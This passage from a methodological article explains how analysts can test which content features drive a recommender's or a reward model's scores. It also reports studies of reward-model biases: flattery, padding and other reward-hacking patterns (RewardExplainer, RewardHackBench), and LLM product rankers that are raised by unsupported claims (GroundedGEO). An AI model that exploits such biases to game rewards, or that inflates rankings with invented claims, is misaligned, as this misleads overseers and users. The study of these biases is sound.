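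The 17,000 user-post pairs in the top slice are also not independent, since one popular post may appear in several hundred of them. To estimate the margin of error, the analyst should therefore resample whole users and whole posts many times and recompute the lift each time. The spread of the lift across users is worth reporting too.

An analyst with a labelled pool can change the scoring rule and see which posts rise or fall. Li and Gao rebuilt X's 2023 ranker, calibrated it on posts about the 2024 US election, and simulated how posts spread under different rules. Among posts with the same total engagement, replies made up 33.0 per cent of the engagement on low-credibility posts and 46.4 per cent on high-credibility ones. Changing the weights did little to narrow the gap in exposure between the two groups and sometimes widened it. A rule that held a post's score down until its predicted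 replies and quotes were high enough did narrow the gap. These exposure results are simulated, and they assume that replies are a sign of thought, which angry replies may not be.

### What else do the top posts have in common?

Angry posts may score high because large accounts write more of them, or because they are short or recent. A regression estimates how the score varies with each attribute while holding the others fixed:

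s(u,i) − s̄(u) = Σₐ βₐ [xₐ(i) − x̄ₐ(u)] + error

Here xₐ(i) is 1 if item i has attribute a and 0 if it doesn't, and a bar marks an average over user u's pool. The coefficient βₐ is the difference in score associated with the attribute among posts in the same user's pool. Control variables, such as the post's age, enter the sum in the same way.

Subtracting each user's averages matters because some people react to nearly everything. For example, two invented users, Ann and Ben, might each have a pool of 100 posts, 60 per cent political for Ann and 20 per cent for Ben. The model gives every post 0.8 for Ann and 0.2 for Ben, so politics makes no difference to either user's scores. Yet if the analyst combines the 200 user-post pairs, political posts average 0.65 and the rest 0.40, because most of the political posts are Ann's. Taking the top slice over all pairs at once has the same flaw, because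 the slice would contain only Ann's posts and give politics a lift of 1.5.

Differences between authors can mislead in a similar way. Singh, Majumdar and Kumar (2026), in *Predicting Social Media Engagement using Machine Learning*, studied 32,456 Facebook posts from 162 furniture brands. A model given only the brand's identity explained 69 per cent of the variance in engagement. Adding everything they could measure about the post and its timing raised this to 82 per cent. In such data, an attribute that popular brands favour would appear to increase engagement even if it had no effect. Comparing posts by the same author removes most of the problem, but it can't show the effect of tone for authors who always write in the same tone.

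Age, popularity and format also confound results. Chan, Choi and colleagues (2025) show this for a real feed in *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media*. They studied r/popular, Reddit's feed of trending posts, which has the same order for everyone, so they didn't need to sample users. They recorded its top 100 posts every two minutes for 11 months, sampled 10,000 posts, and modelled whether a post would still be near the top two minutes later. The table shows how the odds of staying near the top changed when a feature doubled or, in the last row, when a post was a link instead of an image.

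| Feature | Staying in top 50 | Staying in top 25 | Staying in top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | −39% | −39% | −43% |
| Number of comments | +92% | +105% | +84% |
| Share of toxic or removed comments | +3% | +5% | +17% |
| Upvotes minus downvotes | −48% | −53% | −57% |
| Link instead of image | +89% | +10% | −18% |

Reddit is unlikely to penalise posts for being liked, and Chan and colleagues suspect that the vote total is correlated with something they did not observe. Part of the explanation may be that the model also controls for age and recent votes. If two posts have the same age and the same votes in the last ten minutes, the one with more votes overall got them earlier and is probably declining in popularity. The coefficient on anger in a regression of scores can mislead in the same way if the controls include something closely related to anger.

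The last row shows that links do better than images in the top 50 but worse in the top 10, so an analyst who looked at only one cut-off would miss the reversal. It helps to compute lifts at several depths, including the ten or so posts that a person sees before they stop scrolling.

Adding controls to a regression doesn't always improve it. If an angry post attracts replies and the ranking model then predicts more replies because of them, anger raises the score partly through the existing replies. Controlling for those replies removes that part of anger's effect. Leaving them out credits anger with replies that the post may have drawn for another reason, such as a famous author. Regression can't separate these causes, so doing that requires tests that change the content itself.

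### SHAP values and engagement studies

A regression like the one above gives each attribute a fixed effect, but anger may matter more in a long post than in a short one. Models made of many decision trees can capture this, and analysts often explain them with *SHAP values*, which divide one prediction among the features that went into it. The method starts from the average prediction, reveals the features one at a time, and notes how far each moves the prediction. Since the order matters, it averages over all orders:

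φₐ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {a}) − v(S) ]

φₐ is the SHAP value of feature a, n is the number of features, S runs over all sets of the other features, and v(S) is the expected prediction when only the features in S are known. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before a.

Suppose the average score is 0.30. The expected score is 0.40 given only that a post is angry, 0.32 given only that it is long, and 0.50 given both. Anger adds 0.10 when considered first and 0.18 when considered second, so its SHAP value is the average of the two, 0.14. Length adds 0.02 or 0.10, so its SHAP value is 0.06. The two SHAP values add up to 0.20, the gap between this post's score and the average score.

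Ozegovic, Ruprechter and Helic (2026), in *Reddit's Appetite*, used SHAP values to study which meals draw the most discussion on r/Food, where users post photos of food. They estimated each meal's calories by matching its title to a US government food database. They trained a model to distinguish 3,003 heavily discussed posts, the top 1 per cent by comments, from 3,003 posts with at most one comment. They measured its performance by ROC-AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random discussed post above a random ignored one (0.5 is guessing). Control features such as time of day and the user's experience gave 0.644. Adding calories, protein, fat and carbohydrates raised this to 0.675, while adding features of the photo instead raised it to 0.753. In the full model, calorie density was the ninth most important of 33 features, and higher density pushed the prediction towards heavy discussion.

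Adding the nutritional features to the photo barely improved predictions, and the two together reached only 0.754. People may be responding to the sight of melted cheese, which also happens to be high in calories. Ozegovic and colleagues also read the mean SHAP value of 0.11 for calorie density as an 11 per cent change in probability. SHAP values for this kind of model are usually in log-odds unless the analyst asks for probabilities, and near a probability of 50 per cent, a change of 0.11 in log-odds is less than three percentage points.

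In the furniture study, the model predicted an engagement score that counted a reaction as 1, a comment as 5 and a share as 10. Features describing how a post departed from its brand's habits accounted for 51 per cent of the model's total feature importance, visual features for 32 per cent and text for 13 per cent. Singh and colleagues report that using more hashtags was associated with more engagement, but using more than the brand usually does was associated with less. These two features overlap so much that the split of credit between them is hard to interpret. The study also inferred the direction of each feature's effect from the sign of its mean SHAP value, which is weak evidence because SHAP values average close to zero over the data used to set the baseline.

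Both studies model the engagement that posts received, not a platform's own ranker. That engagement partly depends on whom the platform showed the posts to. The same tools would work on a ranker if the analyst replaced the comment counts with the ranker's scores.

Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, apply SHAP values to reward models that score language models' answers to prompts. They gave the reward models four extra inputs: the answer's length, its toxicity, whether it refused the request, and how closely it matched the prompt in meaning. Each input had a weak effect alone, but combinations influenced the scores, which a list of lifts would not show. However, the explanations apply to the reward models with the added inputs, and a developer who wants to understand an existing reward model would need to explain it without adding any.

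### Finding attributes that nobody listed

Lift and regression can only test attributes that someone thought of. In the furniture study, the third most important feature was a component of an image model's output that had no clear meaning, and Singh and colleagues left it off their chart.

One remedy is to give a language model a batch of high-scoring posts and a batch of low-scoring ones and ask how they differ. *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (2022) set out this approach, in which GPT-3 proposes differences from a small sample and a second model checks each proposal on a larger one. Random samples from two similar groups may not show how the groups differ, so the method picks texts that illustrate the difference. GPT-3 often proposed descriptions of a whole group, such as "more likely to include slang", so *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional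 Differences via Language Descriptions* (2023) adds a step that rewrites them as descriptions that can be checked against a single post, such as "includes slang".

A prompt can hold only a limited number of posts, and most methods of this kind then need a language model to read every text for every proposal. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) presents HypotheSAEs, a method that avoids most of that reading. It turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and trains a sparse autoencoder to rewrite each embedding as a few active features out of many. A regression with a penalty that sets most coefficients to zero then picks the features that best predict the outcome. A language model reads examples only after this step, to describe each chosen feature in words, such as "asks a question directly to the reader".

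The description might fit the feature badly, so Movva and colleagues prove a bound on the damage. Let Z mark the texts where a feature is active, Ẑ the texts that match its description, and Y an outcome between 0 and 1. Call S the *separation*, the absolute difference in average Y between texts with and without the property. Then

|S(Ẑ) − S(Z)| ≤ (1 − min(recall, precision)) / min(Pr[Ẑ = 0], Pr[Z = 0])

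Precision is how often the feature is active when the description fits, and recall is how often the description fits when the feature is active. If both are 0.9 and neither the feature nor the description applies to more than 5 per cent of texts, the right-hand side is at most 0.1/0.95, or about 0.105. If the feature's separation is 0.25, the description's separation is then at least 0.145. For a recommender, Y could be a post's percentile within a user's pool, which always lies between 0 and 1.

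Movva and colleagues tested the method on headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in the US Congress, generating 20 hypotheses for each. On held-out texts, 45 of the 60 hypotheses were statistically significant predictors, compared with 24, 23 and 20 for three other methods. On the speeches, the method took 18 minutes and cost $1.29, while the most expensive of the other methods took 15 hours and cost $70 on a smaller sample.

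The headlines came from Upworthy, a news site that had randomly shown readers different headlines for the same article. Surprise, embarrassment and a focus on a woman's personal journey were associated with more clicks, while questions to the reader, environmental issues and actions that benefit a community were associated with fewer. Mentions of photography or images had the largest separation, 0.26, but on its own this feature predicted the better headline barely above chance (ROC-AUC 0.51), probably because few headlines have it. Because readers were assigned at random, differences in clicks between two versions come from the headlines, but we can't tell from this which of the many differences in wording was responsible.

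If an analyst tests 1,000 features unrelated to the score at the usual 5 per cent threshold, about 50 will pass by chance. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) therefore argues that methods which generate many hypotheses need tests designed for that. Movva and colleagues divided the 5 per cent threshold by 20 and tested on fresh texts. For a recommender, the fresh sample should contain both new users and new posts.

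The descriptions can be surprisingly specific. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares answers from different language models, describing each difference in a sentence and measuring its size. For example, corrupted characters were 35 percentage points more common in one model's answers than in another's, which few people would have thought to check. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* that sparse autoencoders are especially good at this kind of discovery, even if they may be less effective for acting on concepts that researchers already know.

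### Learning from pairs

Reward models for language models often learn from pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to such data. They subtract one answer's embedding from the other's and train the autoencoder on the difference. It has 32 features, about four of which are active for a typical pair. A language model then describes the features, and a regression estimates how much each one changes an answer's chance of being preferred, holding the difference in length constant. Without that control, features that mostly track length show up as preferences.

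Across seven datasets, the features achieved 67 per cent of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing. In one dataset, some annotators had explained their choices, and 60 per cent of the explanations matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33 per cent for inactive features picked at random. Movva and colleagues also found more than one and a half times as many significant preferences with their method as with *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), an older method that prompts a language model to turn the same kind of data into written principles.

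On LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, often because the other chatbot had supplied something toxic. Movva and colleagues reversed the preference labels on up to 1,000 pairs of answers where this refusal feature was strongest, then trained a new reward model. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9 to 46.2 per cent, where random guessing would score 25 per cent. This is better evidence than a correlation because changing the labels changed what the reward model learned.

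A feature's description can mislead. In a dataset called Community Alignment, answers that stressed environmental sustainability were 34 points less likely to win, although three-quarters of the annotators placed themselves at the centre or on the left. The examples suggest that people were rejecting answers that brought up sustainability when it was irrelevant to the question. A reward model could still learn to give the topic itself a lower score. A feature's effect can also reverse between settings. Reddit users liked flippant jokes but annotators in another dataset disliked them, so pooled data might show no effect. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) points out that the feature-selection step can take background variables such as the setting into account.

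For a ranking model, an analyst could pair a high-scoring and a low-scoring post from the same user's pool. Like centring, this removes differences between users. Matching the posts on author and age would remove those differences too. *RewardExplainer* (2026) takes a similar approach to a language-model reward model. It used 50 scored pairs of answers to find candidate patterns, then filtered them with counterfactual tests. This identified six patterns that may exploit the reward model, including redundant elaboration and prestigious-sounding language.

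Known biases are still worth checking for. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five strong reward models for language models and found that well-known biases involving length, flattery and overconfidence persisted, along with less familiar ones, such as a preference for the style of particular models.

### Scoring every possible answer

All these methods start from a sample, so they miss whatever the sample doesn't contain. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) removed that limit for answers one token long (a token is a word, word fragment or symbol that a language model reads and writes). They used ten open reward models for language models to score every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each vocabulary had about 128,000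 or 256,000 tokens.

The reward models' scores differed more than their similar training would suggest. Of two models from the same developer, one scored variants of "love" highest and the other "freedom". The first model's lowest-scoring items were mostly slurs and words for violence, while the second's included many fragments of computer code. Both gave very low scores to some names for minority groups, perhaps because such names appear so often in the rejected answers used in training. A ranking model trained on user reports could also learn to score these names low.

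Most tokens got low scores and a few got much higher ones. In eight of the ten models, the score varied more with sentiment among positive words than among negative ones. Rewording the question to ask for the worst thing ever made the models, on average, more sensitive to differences among negative words instead. Many tokens scored poorly on both questions and a few, such as "depends", scored well on both, so the "worst" ranking was not simply the "best" ranking reversed.

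The models also tended to favour common words. More frequent words scored significantly higher in all ten models when the question asked for the "best" thing, in eight for "greatest" and in seven for "worst". Positive words are more common in English, which could explain part of this, so Christian and colleagues controlled for sentiment. The counts were then two for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". The bias therefore seems to hold for "worst", but for "best" it may have been mostly a preference for positive words.

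Christian and colleagues had the models rank more than 7,000 things and concepts that visitors to a website had ranked by choosing between two at a time. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ, where 1 is perfect agreement) averaged 0.29 between people and models and 0.55 between models. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, and another ranked "Sports bra" first. The website's visitors aren't a representative sample, so the gap between people and models is weaker evidence than the disagreement between models.

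Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used 54 versions of the question in a follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. Reward models built on Meta's Llama favoured words about individual achievement, and those built on Google's Gemma favoured words about relationships. The difference remained when both kinds learned from the same preference data, and it also appeared in the underlying language models. A recommender that uses a language model to read posts could inherit preferences in this way, and the platform would not be able to identify their source from its own data.

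### Whole catalogues and machine-written posts

A recommender's catalogue is finite, so in principle an analyst can score all of it. Scoring ten million items for each of 1,000 users would take about 28 hours at 100,000 user-item pairs a second. Scoring the whole catalogue avoids relying on a candidate pool that the score has already filtered. It also works for identifier-based models, as long as each item has an ID that the model learned in training. Given the bias towards frequent tokens, the analyst could also check whether items that appeared often in the training data score higher than similar items that didn't.

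There are too many possible long posts to score them all. Christian and colleagues instead started from a string of tokens and repeatedly swapped some of them to raise or lower the reward. The highest-scoring answers they found were often ungrammatical and full of emoji, and the lowest-scoring were mostly scraps of code. Movva and colleagues question how far even the single-word results extend to the prompts people use.

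Extreme scores also tend to contain large model errors. Suppose that every item deserves the same score and the model adds normally distributed noise. The highest of 1,500 scores will then be about 3.4 standard deviations above the average, and the highest of 256,000 about 4.6. Scoring more items therefore raises the top score even when no item is better than the rest. Scoring a whole catalogue also takes the ranking model beyond its training data, which comes mostly from items that the platform chose to show to each user. For example, that data contains nothing close to a Portuguese fishing video shown to someone who reads only Korean.

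Christian and colleagues met a similar problem in the follow-up. They treated the difference between two language models as a reward, using the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities for each token, and junk tokens that neither model would ever produce came out on top. Their solution was to weight the difference by how likely the token is:

½(p + q)(log q − log p)

where p and q are the two models' probabilities for the token. A junk token that goes from one in a trillion to one in a billion has a log ratio of 6.9 but a weighted value of about 0.000000003. A word that goes from 5 to 50 per cent has a log ratio of only 2.3 and a weighted value of 0.63. An analyst of a recommender could similarly weight each item's score, measured from the user's average, by how often the item enters that user's candidate pool. Items that no user would ever receive then drop out of the list.

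If the ranking model takes post content as input, a language model can write posts for it to score, including kinds that are still rare on the platform but that creators might produce once they learned what ranks well. Asking for posts that a person might write avoids the strings of emoji, but the posts will share the language model's style, which may affect their scores. The analyst also has to give each post an author, an age and a number of replies before the ranking model can score it. If that model relies heavily on past engagement, choosing fifty replies instead of zero may change the score more than anything in the text.

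## Does the content feature cause the score?

Any plain comparison of posts with and without an attribute, including a lift, also reflects whatever else differs between them, such as how popular their authors are. So a lift of 3 for anger doesn't show that the model would have scored the same posts lower if they had been written calmly. A regression can adjust for those other differences only if the analyst has measured them.

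Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, a paper on reward models for language models, ask instead how the score of a single text would change if one attribute changed and nothing else did. For a recommender, let i₁ be a version of item i that has the attribute and i₀ a version that lacks it, alike in every other way. The effect of the attribute is

τ = E[ s(u,i₁) − s(u,i₀) ]

where E is the average over users and items. Statisticians call this an average treatment effect. Usually only one of the two versions exists, so the analyst has to make the other. A *counterfactual edit* is a changed version of an item in which one attribute differs and the rest stays as constant as possible.

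The answer can depend on which items the average covers. Suppose that calming angry posts lowers their scores by 0.08 on average, while making calm posts angry raises theirs by only 0.02. If 8 per cent of the pool is angry, the average effect across the pool is 0.08 × 0.08 + 0.92 × 0.02, or about 0.025. The 0.08 is the right figure for what angry authors would lose by calming down, and the 0.02 is the right one for what everyone else could gain by getting angry.

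### Editing a post and scoring it again

Counterfactual editing requires a ranking model that takes the post's text as input. The analyst chooses an attribute and tells a language model to rewrite the post, for example to make it calm and change nothing else. The wording of the instruction in effect defines the attribute, because a rewriter told to remove insults will make different edits from one told to remove every sign of annoyance. Reber and colleagues recommend reading the rewrites and revising the instruction until they look right. Their own rewriter often answered texts phrased as questions instead of rewriting them, so they told it not to.

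The analyst then checks that each new version is calm and still makes the same claim. If "The council lied to us about the bridge again" becomes "The council has published an update on the bridge", the rewrite has removed the accusation as well as the anger, and either change could lower the score. A second language model can check all the pairs while people check a sample. The analyst should also drop posts that the attribute doesn't apply to. For example, when Reber and colleagues' rewriter had to give a neutral question about folding clothes a negative tone, it wrote about clothes that were "annoyingly the same size".

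The ranking model scores both versions for the same users, with the same author, age and number of existing replies. Because the number of replies is fixed, the test leaves out any effect anger has on the score by attracting replies.

The analyst averages the difference in score over users for each post, then averages those results over posts. If 400 posts have an average difference of 0.08 and a standard deviation of 0.30, the standard error is 0.30/√400 = 0.015, and the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.11. Adding users makes each post's difference more precise, but the sample still has only 400 posts.

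When the score is a weighted sum, the analyst can also break the score difference down by behaviour, as for any two posts. Suppose that anger raises the probability of a reply by 0.02 and the probability of a "not interested" tap by 0.0005. With X's August weights, the extra replies add 0.100 to the score and the extra taps subtract 0.022, for a net effect of 0.078. Halving the reply weight would cut the effect to 0.028. With this breakdown, the analyst can calculate the effect of new weights without making any new edits.

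### The rewriter's own style

Language models rarely change only what they are told to. A model told to make a post calmer may also correct the spelling and remove the slang, and those changes may also affect the ranking model's score. Reber and colleagues deal with this by rewriting the post a second time, back to its original tone.

| Version | Tone | Style | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Angry | Author's | 0.60 |
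| First rewrite | Calm | Language model's | 0.40 |
| Second rewrite | Angry | Language model's | 0.48 |

Comparing the original with the calm rewrite gives an effect of 0.20. But the second rewrite is angry, like the original, and still scores 0.12 lower, so rewriting alone lowered the score by that much. The two rewrites share the language model's style, and comparing them gives an effect of 0.08, less than half the first estimate.

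Reber and colleagues prove that this double rewrite gives the right answer on average under two conditions. The first is that the rewriter's accidental changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. The second is that these changes simply add to the score or subtract from it, whatever the tone. In symbols, the score has to take the form

s = f(a,z) + g(ξ)

where a is 1 if the attribute is present and 0 if it isn't, z stands for everything that rewriting leaves alone, and ξ for what it changes by accident. The difference between an angry and a calm rewrite is then

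f(1,z) − f(0,z) + g(ξ₂) − g(ξ₁)

If the accidental changes ξ₁ and ξ₂ come from the same distribution, the two g terms cancel on average and leave the effect of the attribute.

In a feed, the second condition could easily fail. Suppose slang makes an angry post seem sincere and raises its score by 0.12, but does nothing for a calm one. The three scores in the table would not change. But a calm version in the author's own slang would score 0.40, so anger would raise the original post's score by 0.20. The corrected figure of 0.08 would be the effect of anger in a post written in the language model's style. To check for this, the analyst could ask people to rewrite some posts while keeping the author's slang.

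Reber and colleagues tested the method by measuring how much beginning with a vowel affected a film review's reward model score, an effect that should be about zero. They added typos only to the reviews that began with a vowel. Their rewriter, GPT-4o, corrected the typos without being told to. In one example, the score rose from −7.6 to −5.6 after the first rewrite and stayed there after the second. As the share of misspelled words grew, an initial vowel appeared to lower the score more and more in both the plain comparison and the single rewrite, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice costs about $60.

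On leading reward models, plain comparisons gave much larger effects than the double rewrite for length, complexity and helpfulness, but smaller effects for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known bias towards long answers may be mainly an artefact of plain comparisons.

### Do people prefer the same versions?

A reward model may respond to an attribute because people do. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared reward models with people, using double-rewritten pairs of answers to users' questions. They studied five attributes: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). For each attribute, people judged 100 pairs. Each pair received three judgments, and the majority decided.

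Four reward models for language models disagreed with people's majority choice in 39.4 per cent of cases on average. For jargon and vagueness the figure was above 50 per cent, so random choices would have matched people's better. The comparison with people is necessary because they may share a model's strong preference. The models chose the version with a list 89.5 per cent of the time, but people liked lists about as much, and the two disagreed in only about 15 per cent of cases. The longer version won 60.1 per cent of the time, which suggests that some preference for length remains even with the double rewrite.

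The training data is part of the explanation. When only one of two answers contained jargon, annotators had chosen it 54.4 per cent of the time; when only one contained a list, they had chosen it 65.5 per cent of the time. The reward models seem to have exaggerated these preferences. On the edited pairs, the average correlation between having more of an attribute and being chosen was +0.36 for the models and −0.12 for people. A ranking model trained on clicks could exaggerate a slight preference in the same way, though Bharadwaj and colleagues did not test one.

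The researchers then retrained the reward models on extra pairs of answers, having added more of the attribute to the rejected answer in each pair. Average disagreement with people fell to 32.5 per cent. It fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose by 4.7 points for lists and 3.8 for sycophancy, which the original models had not favoured more than people did. Correcting a reward model for every attribute with a large effect is therefore likely to make some of its judgments worse.

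### Edits that reverse a choice

An average effect doesn't show how often an edit changes which of two items comes first. Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024) measured this for language-model reward models in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*. They start with two answers to the same prompt and have GPT-4o make the preferred one worse, or the other one better, on one of 15 attributes, such as clarity or harmlessness. To keep the changes small, GPT-4o first picks out the words relevant to the attribute and then focuses its edits on them. An edit that reverses the reward model's choice is a *counterfactual* explanation of that choice, and an edit that leaves it unchanged is a *semifactual* one. An attribute's *preference flip rate* is the share of its edits that reverse the choice.

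To run the same test on a feed, an analyst would check whether a calm version of a post falls below the next post in the list. The result depends on how close the two posts' original scores were. An edit that lowers a post's score by 0.08 reverses the order if the next post was 0.05 behind, but not if it was 0.20 behind. Flip rates from two pools are therefore hard to compare unless the analyst also reports the changes in score.

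Jiang and colleagues could check their method because only one of their three reward models had trained on a dataset about harmful answers. On prompts from that dataset, this model was the most sensitive to edits that made a preferred answer more harmful, as it should have been. For a prompt about betting on dog fights, it correctly gave the higher score to an answer that avoided helping but, oddly, scored that answer even higher after an edit made it disrespectful to the user. Two larger models also gave higher scores after some disrespectful edits. These edits were single rewrites, so part of the increase may have come from the rewriter's style.

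The method can test only the attributes on its list, and each new pair of answers needs a new set of edits. *RewardExplainer* trains a language model to propose its own explanations. One explanation is that the reward model favours answers that respond directly before giving any context. For the question "Why can cattle fly?", adding a direct denial to the start of the lower-scoring answer raised its score from 0.3 to 3.0, and removing the denial from the higher-scoring answer lowered its score from 7.1 to 5.8.

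The explainer first learns to imitate GPT-4o's explanations of about 4,800 pairs of answers. It then proposes several explanations for each of 4,000 pairs, and a second language model tests each explanation by adding the behaviour it describes to the lower-scoring answer and removing it from the higher-scoring one. An explanation passes if the first answer's score rises and the second's falls. The explainer then trains further, with explanations that passed as good examples and those that failed as bad ones, so it learns what the reward model responds to.

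On 300 new pairs, 38 to 48 per cent of the trained explainer's explanations passed both tests, depending on the reward model and the language model used as the explainer. GPT-4o's explanations passed 35 to 38 per cent of the time, and attributes chosen from Jiang and colleagues' list passed 19 to 23 per cent of the time. In another test, a judge saw two answers and one explanation and had to guess which answer the reward model preferred. With the trained explainer's explanations, the judge was right 82 to 92 per cent of the time. Most of these explanations therefore described a real difference between the answers, but more than half failed at least one test of whether that difference changed the score.

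Passing both tests isn't conclusive either, because any score change in the right direction counts, however small. Each pair also consists of a high-scoring answer and a low-scoring one, so almost any edit might lower the first score and raise the second. Adding and removing an irrelevant behaviour in the same pairs would show how often explanations pass for this reason.

To look for biases, the study kept explanations that passed both tests in cases where the reward model's preferences differed from people's. In one model, it found patterns of padding, using prestigious-sounding language, repeating the user's details, adding related uses nobody had asked about, sounding more decisive than the content justified, and giving precise figures for uncertainty.

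For each of three reward models, the study then added the patterns found in that model to rejected answers and retrained the model on an equal mix of these altered pairs and ordinary pairs. A control version of each model trained on the same total number of pairs, all ordinary. The table shows percentage accuracy on two tests of whether superficial features mislead a reward model.

| Reward model | Test | Original | Ordinary pairs only | With targeted pairs |
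|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| FsfairX | JudgeBiasBench | 62.6 | 65.1 | 70.4 |
| RM-Mistral | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| RM-Mistral | JudgeBiasBench | 69.0 | 70.1 | 74.5 |
| Skywork | RewardHackBench | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |
| Skywork | JudgeBiasBench | 75.8 | 76.4 | 76.6 |

On RewardHackBench, ordinary pairs alone produced 60 to 70 per cent of the improvement, so most of it did not depend on the patterns. On JudgeBiasBench, the targeted pairs accounted for most of the gain in the first two models. Skywork, the best model at the start, barely changed. Accuracy on a general test moved by less than two percentage points in all three models.

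### Claims without evidence

Edits can also change what a text claims. In product search, a seller can easily add specific claims to a description, whether or not they are true. In *GroundedGEO*, Xia, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested whether adding such claims raises a product's rank when a language model does the ranking. For each of 50 searches, the model ranked five products, one of which appeared in several versions.

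| Version | What it adds to the plain description |
|---|---|
| Clean | Nothing |
| Supported | Claims relevant to the search, backed by the listing, reviews or registries |
| Unsupported | Relevant claims of the same type and number, with no backing |
| Neutral | Detail that has little to do with the search |
| Evidence laundering | Unsupported claims worded as if an outside source had made them |

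The four longer versions are matched for length, so length is unlikely to explain a difference between them. Xia and colleagues wrote each one with three sets of claims (specifications, uses and a mixture) and presented the products in three different orders, for 1,950 cases in all. They measured the *rank gain*, which is the number of places a version rises above the clean one, divided by four (the most it could rise or fall).

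One ranker, Qwen2.5-7B, placed the unsupported version above the clean one with all three sets of claims, by 0.065 to 0.092, or roughly a quarter to a third of a place in a list of five. With claims about specifications, the unsupported version also beat the supported one by 0.103 and the neutral one by 0.100. The evidence was weaker for the other two sets. With claims about uses, the unsupported version also clearly beat the neutral one but not the supported one, and with mixed claims it clearly beat only the clean one.

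The other rankers mostly did not show this preference. MiMo-v2.5 showed one significant difference, a gain of 0.068 over the neutral version with specifications, and GLM-5.3-Flash showed none. With 50 searches, small effects could have gone undetected. A separate model that scored each description on its own seemed to show the opposite preference, placing the clean version in the top three 84 per cent of the time and the unsupported version 65 per cent. Adding invented specifications might therefore raise a seller's ranking on one of these systems and lower it on another.

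None of the rankers were given the evidence, so Qwen2.5-7B can't have ranked the claims higher because they lacked support. Something in the wording must have raised their rank. Invented claims can match a search perfectly because they don't have to be true of the product, so they may have ranked higher for seeming more relevant. In that case, "unsupported" would accurately describe the texts that gained but wouldn't explain why they gained. The same could be true of any attribute that depends on information the analyst has and the model isn't given.

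### When the ranking model never sees the text

Editing a post's text can't show whether a content feature causes the score when the ranking model represents posts by identifier. The model treats the edited post as a new item with no history, so if a post rewritten in a calmer tone scores lower, the cause may be the missing history rather than the tone.

X's Phoenix model appears to represent a post by its ID and not its text. A code guide on SkillsMP lists the inputs for a candidate post as the post's ID, its author's ID and the part of the app where it would appear. The code uses hash functions to turn each ID into positions in a table of learned numbers, with two positions per post. An edited post with a new ID could land on positions that the model had learned from unrelated posts, and its score would then depend partly on those posts.

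Anger can still affect such a model through users' replies, and the analyst can change the inputs that carry this information.

One option is to toggle a single input and compare the scores. Bekavac and Mayer propose this test for the blue checkmark in X's 2025 ranking model. Suppose that posts from verified authors score 0.10 higher on average, but toggling the checkmark changes their scores by only 0.01. Most of the gap would then come from other inputs, perhaps including the author's ID, which may give the model much the same information as the checkmark. Because a toggle measures the effect of one input with all the others held fixed, it may understate how much verified authors benefit. It can also create cases that were rare in the model's training data, such as a major newspaper without a checkmark.

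SkillsMP doesn't list verification among Phoenix's inputs, so the newer model may have no verification input to switch on and off. *x just open sourced its algorithm*, from the newsletter helloai, notes that the public scoring code gives verified authors no explicit boost, but that outsiders can't tell whether Phoenix has learned one from authors' IDs. An analyst could instead swap the author ID on a post and see whether its score changes.

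The model also takes the user's history as input, which allows a more direct test of anger. The analyst could delete a user's replies to angry posts from the history and score the candidates again. As a control, the analyst would instead delete the same number of replies to calm posts. If the scores of angry candidates fall more after the first deletion than after the second, the model was using the user's past replies to angry posts to predict new ones.

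Another substitute is to compare *matched pairs* of existing posts, one angry and one calm, by the same author, on the same topic, in the same format and of about the same age. The model scores both posts for the same users. If angry posts score 0.15 higher in the whole pool but only 0.05 higher within pairs, two-thirds of the difference comes from the things the pairs hold constant. Matching on the number of replies as well would remove part of anger's effect, as controlling for replies does in a regression.

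Matching can't rule out differences that nobody recorded. An author may get angry mainly about important events, and people may be replying to the event rather than to the anger. Kim, Oh and Lee, who study length bias in reward models for language models, make pairs with similar content and different lengths, and pairs with similar lengths and different content. An analyst of a feed could also add pairs of equally calm posts, one about a major event and one about a minor event. If the major event raises the score by as much as anger seemed to, anger may not be the cause.

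A platform can go further by publishing an angry and a calm version of the same post, showing each to a random group of users, and comparing the two versions' scores after both have built up a history. Unlike text edits, this experiment measures the effect that anger has on the score through people's reactions.

Nobody seems to have published results from edits, toggles or matched pairs on X's released model. But outsiders can run the pre-trained model from xAI's May 2026 release, a small version of Phoenix with two transformer layers. They could swap authors or delete parts of a user's history, and they could compare matched posts if they separately obtained the text needed to label them. The live model might respond differently from this small one.

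## What do the model's internal features reveal?

With edits, toggles and matched pairs, an analyst changes a ranking model's inputs and compares its scores. An analyst who has the model's parameters can also study the intermediate numbers it computes. If one of these numbers rose with anger or appeals for replies, the analyst could calculate how much it adds to a score. Studying the numbers might also reveal patterns that nobody had thought to test for.

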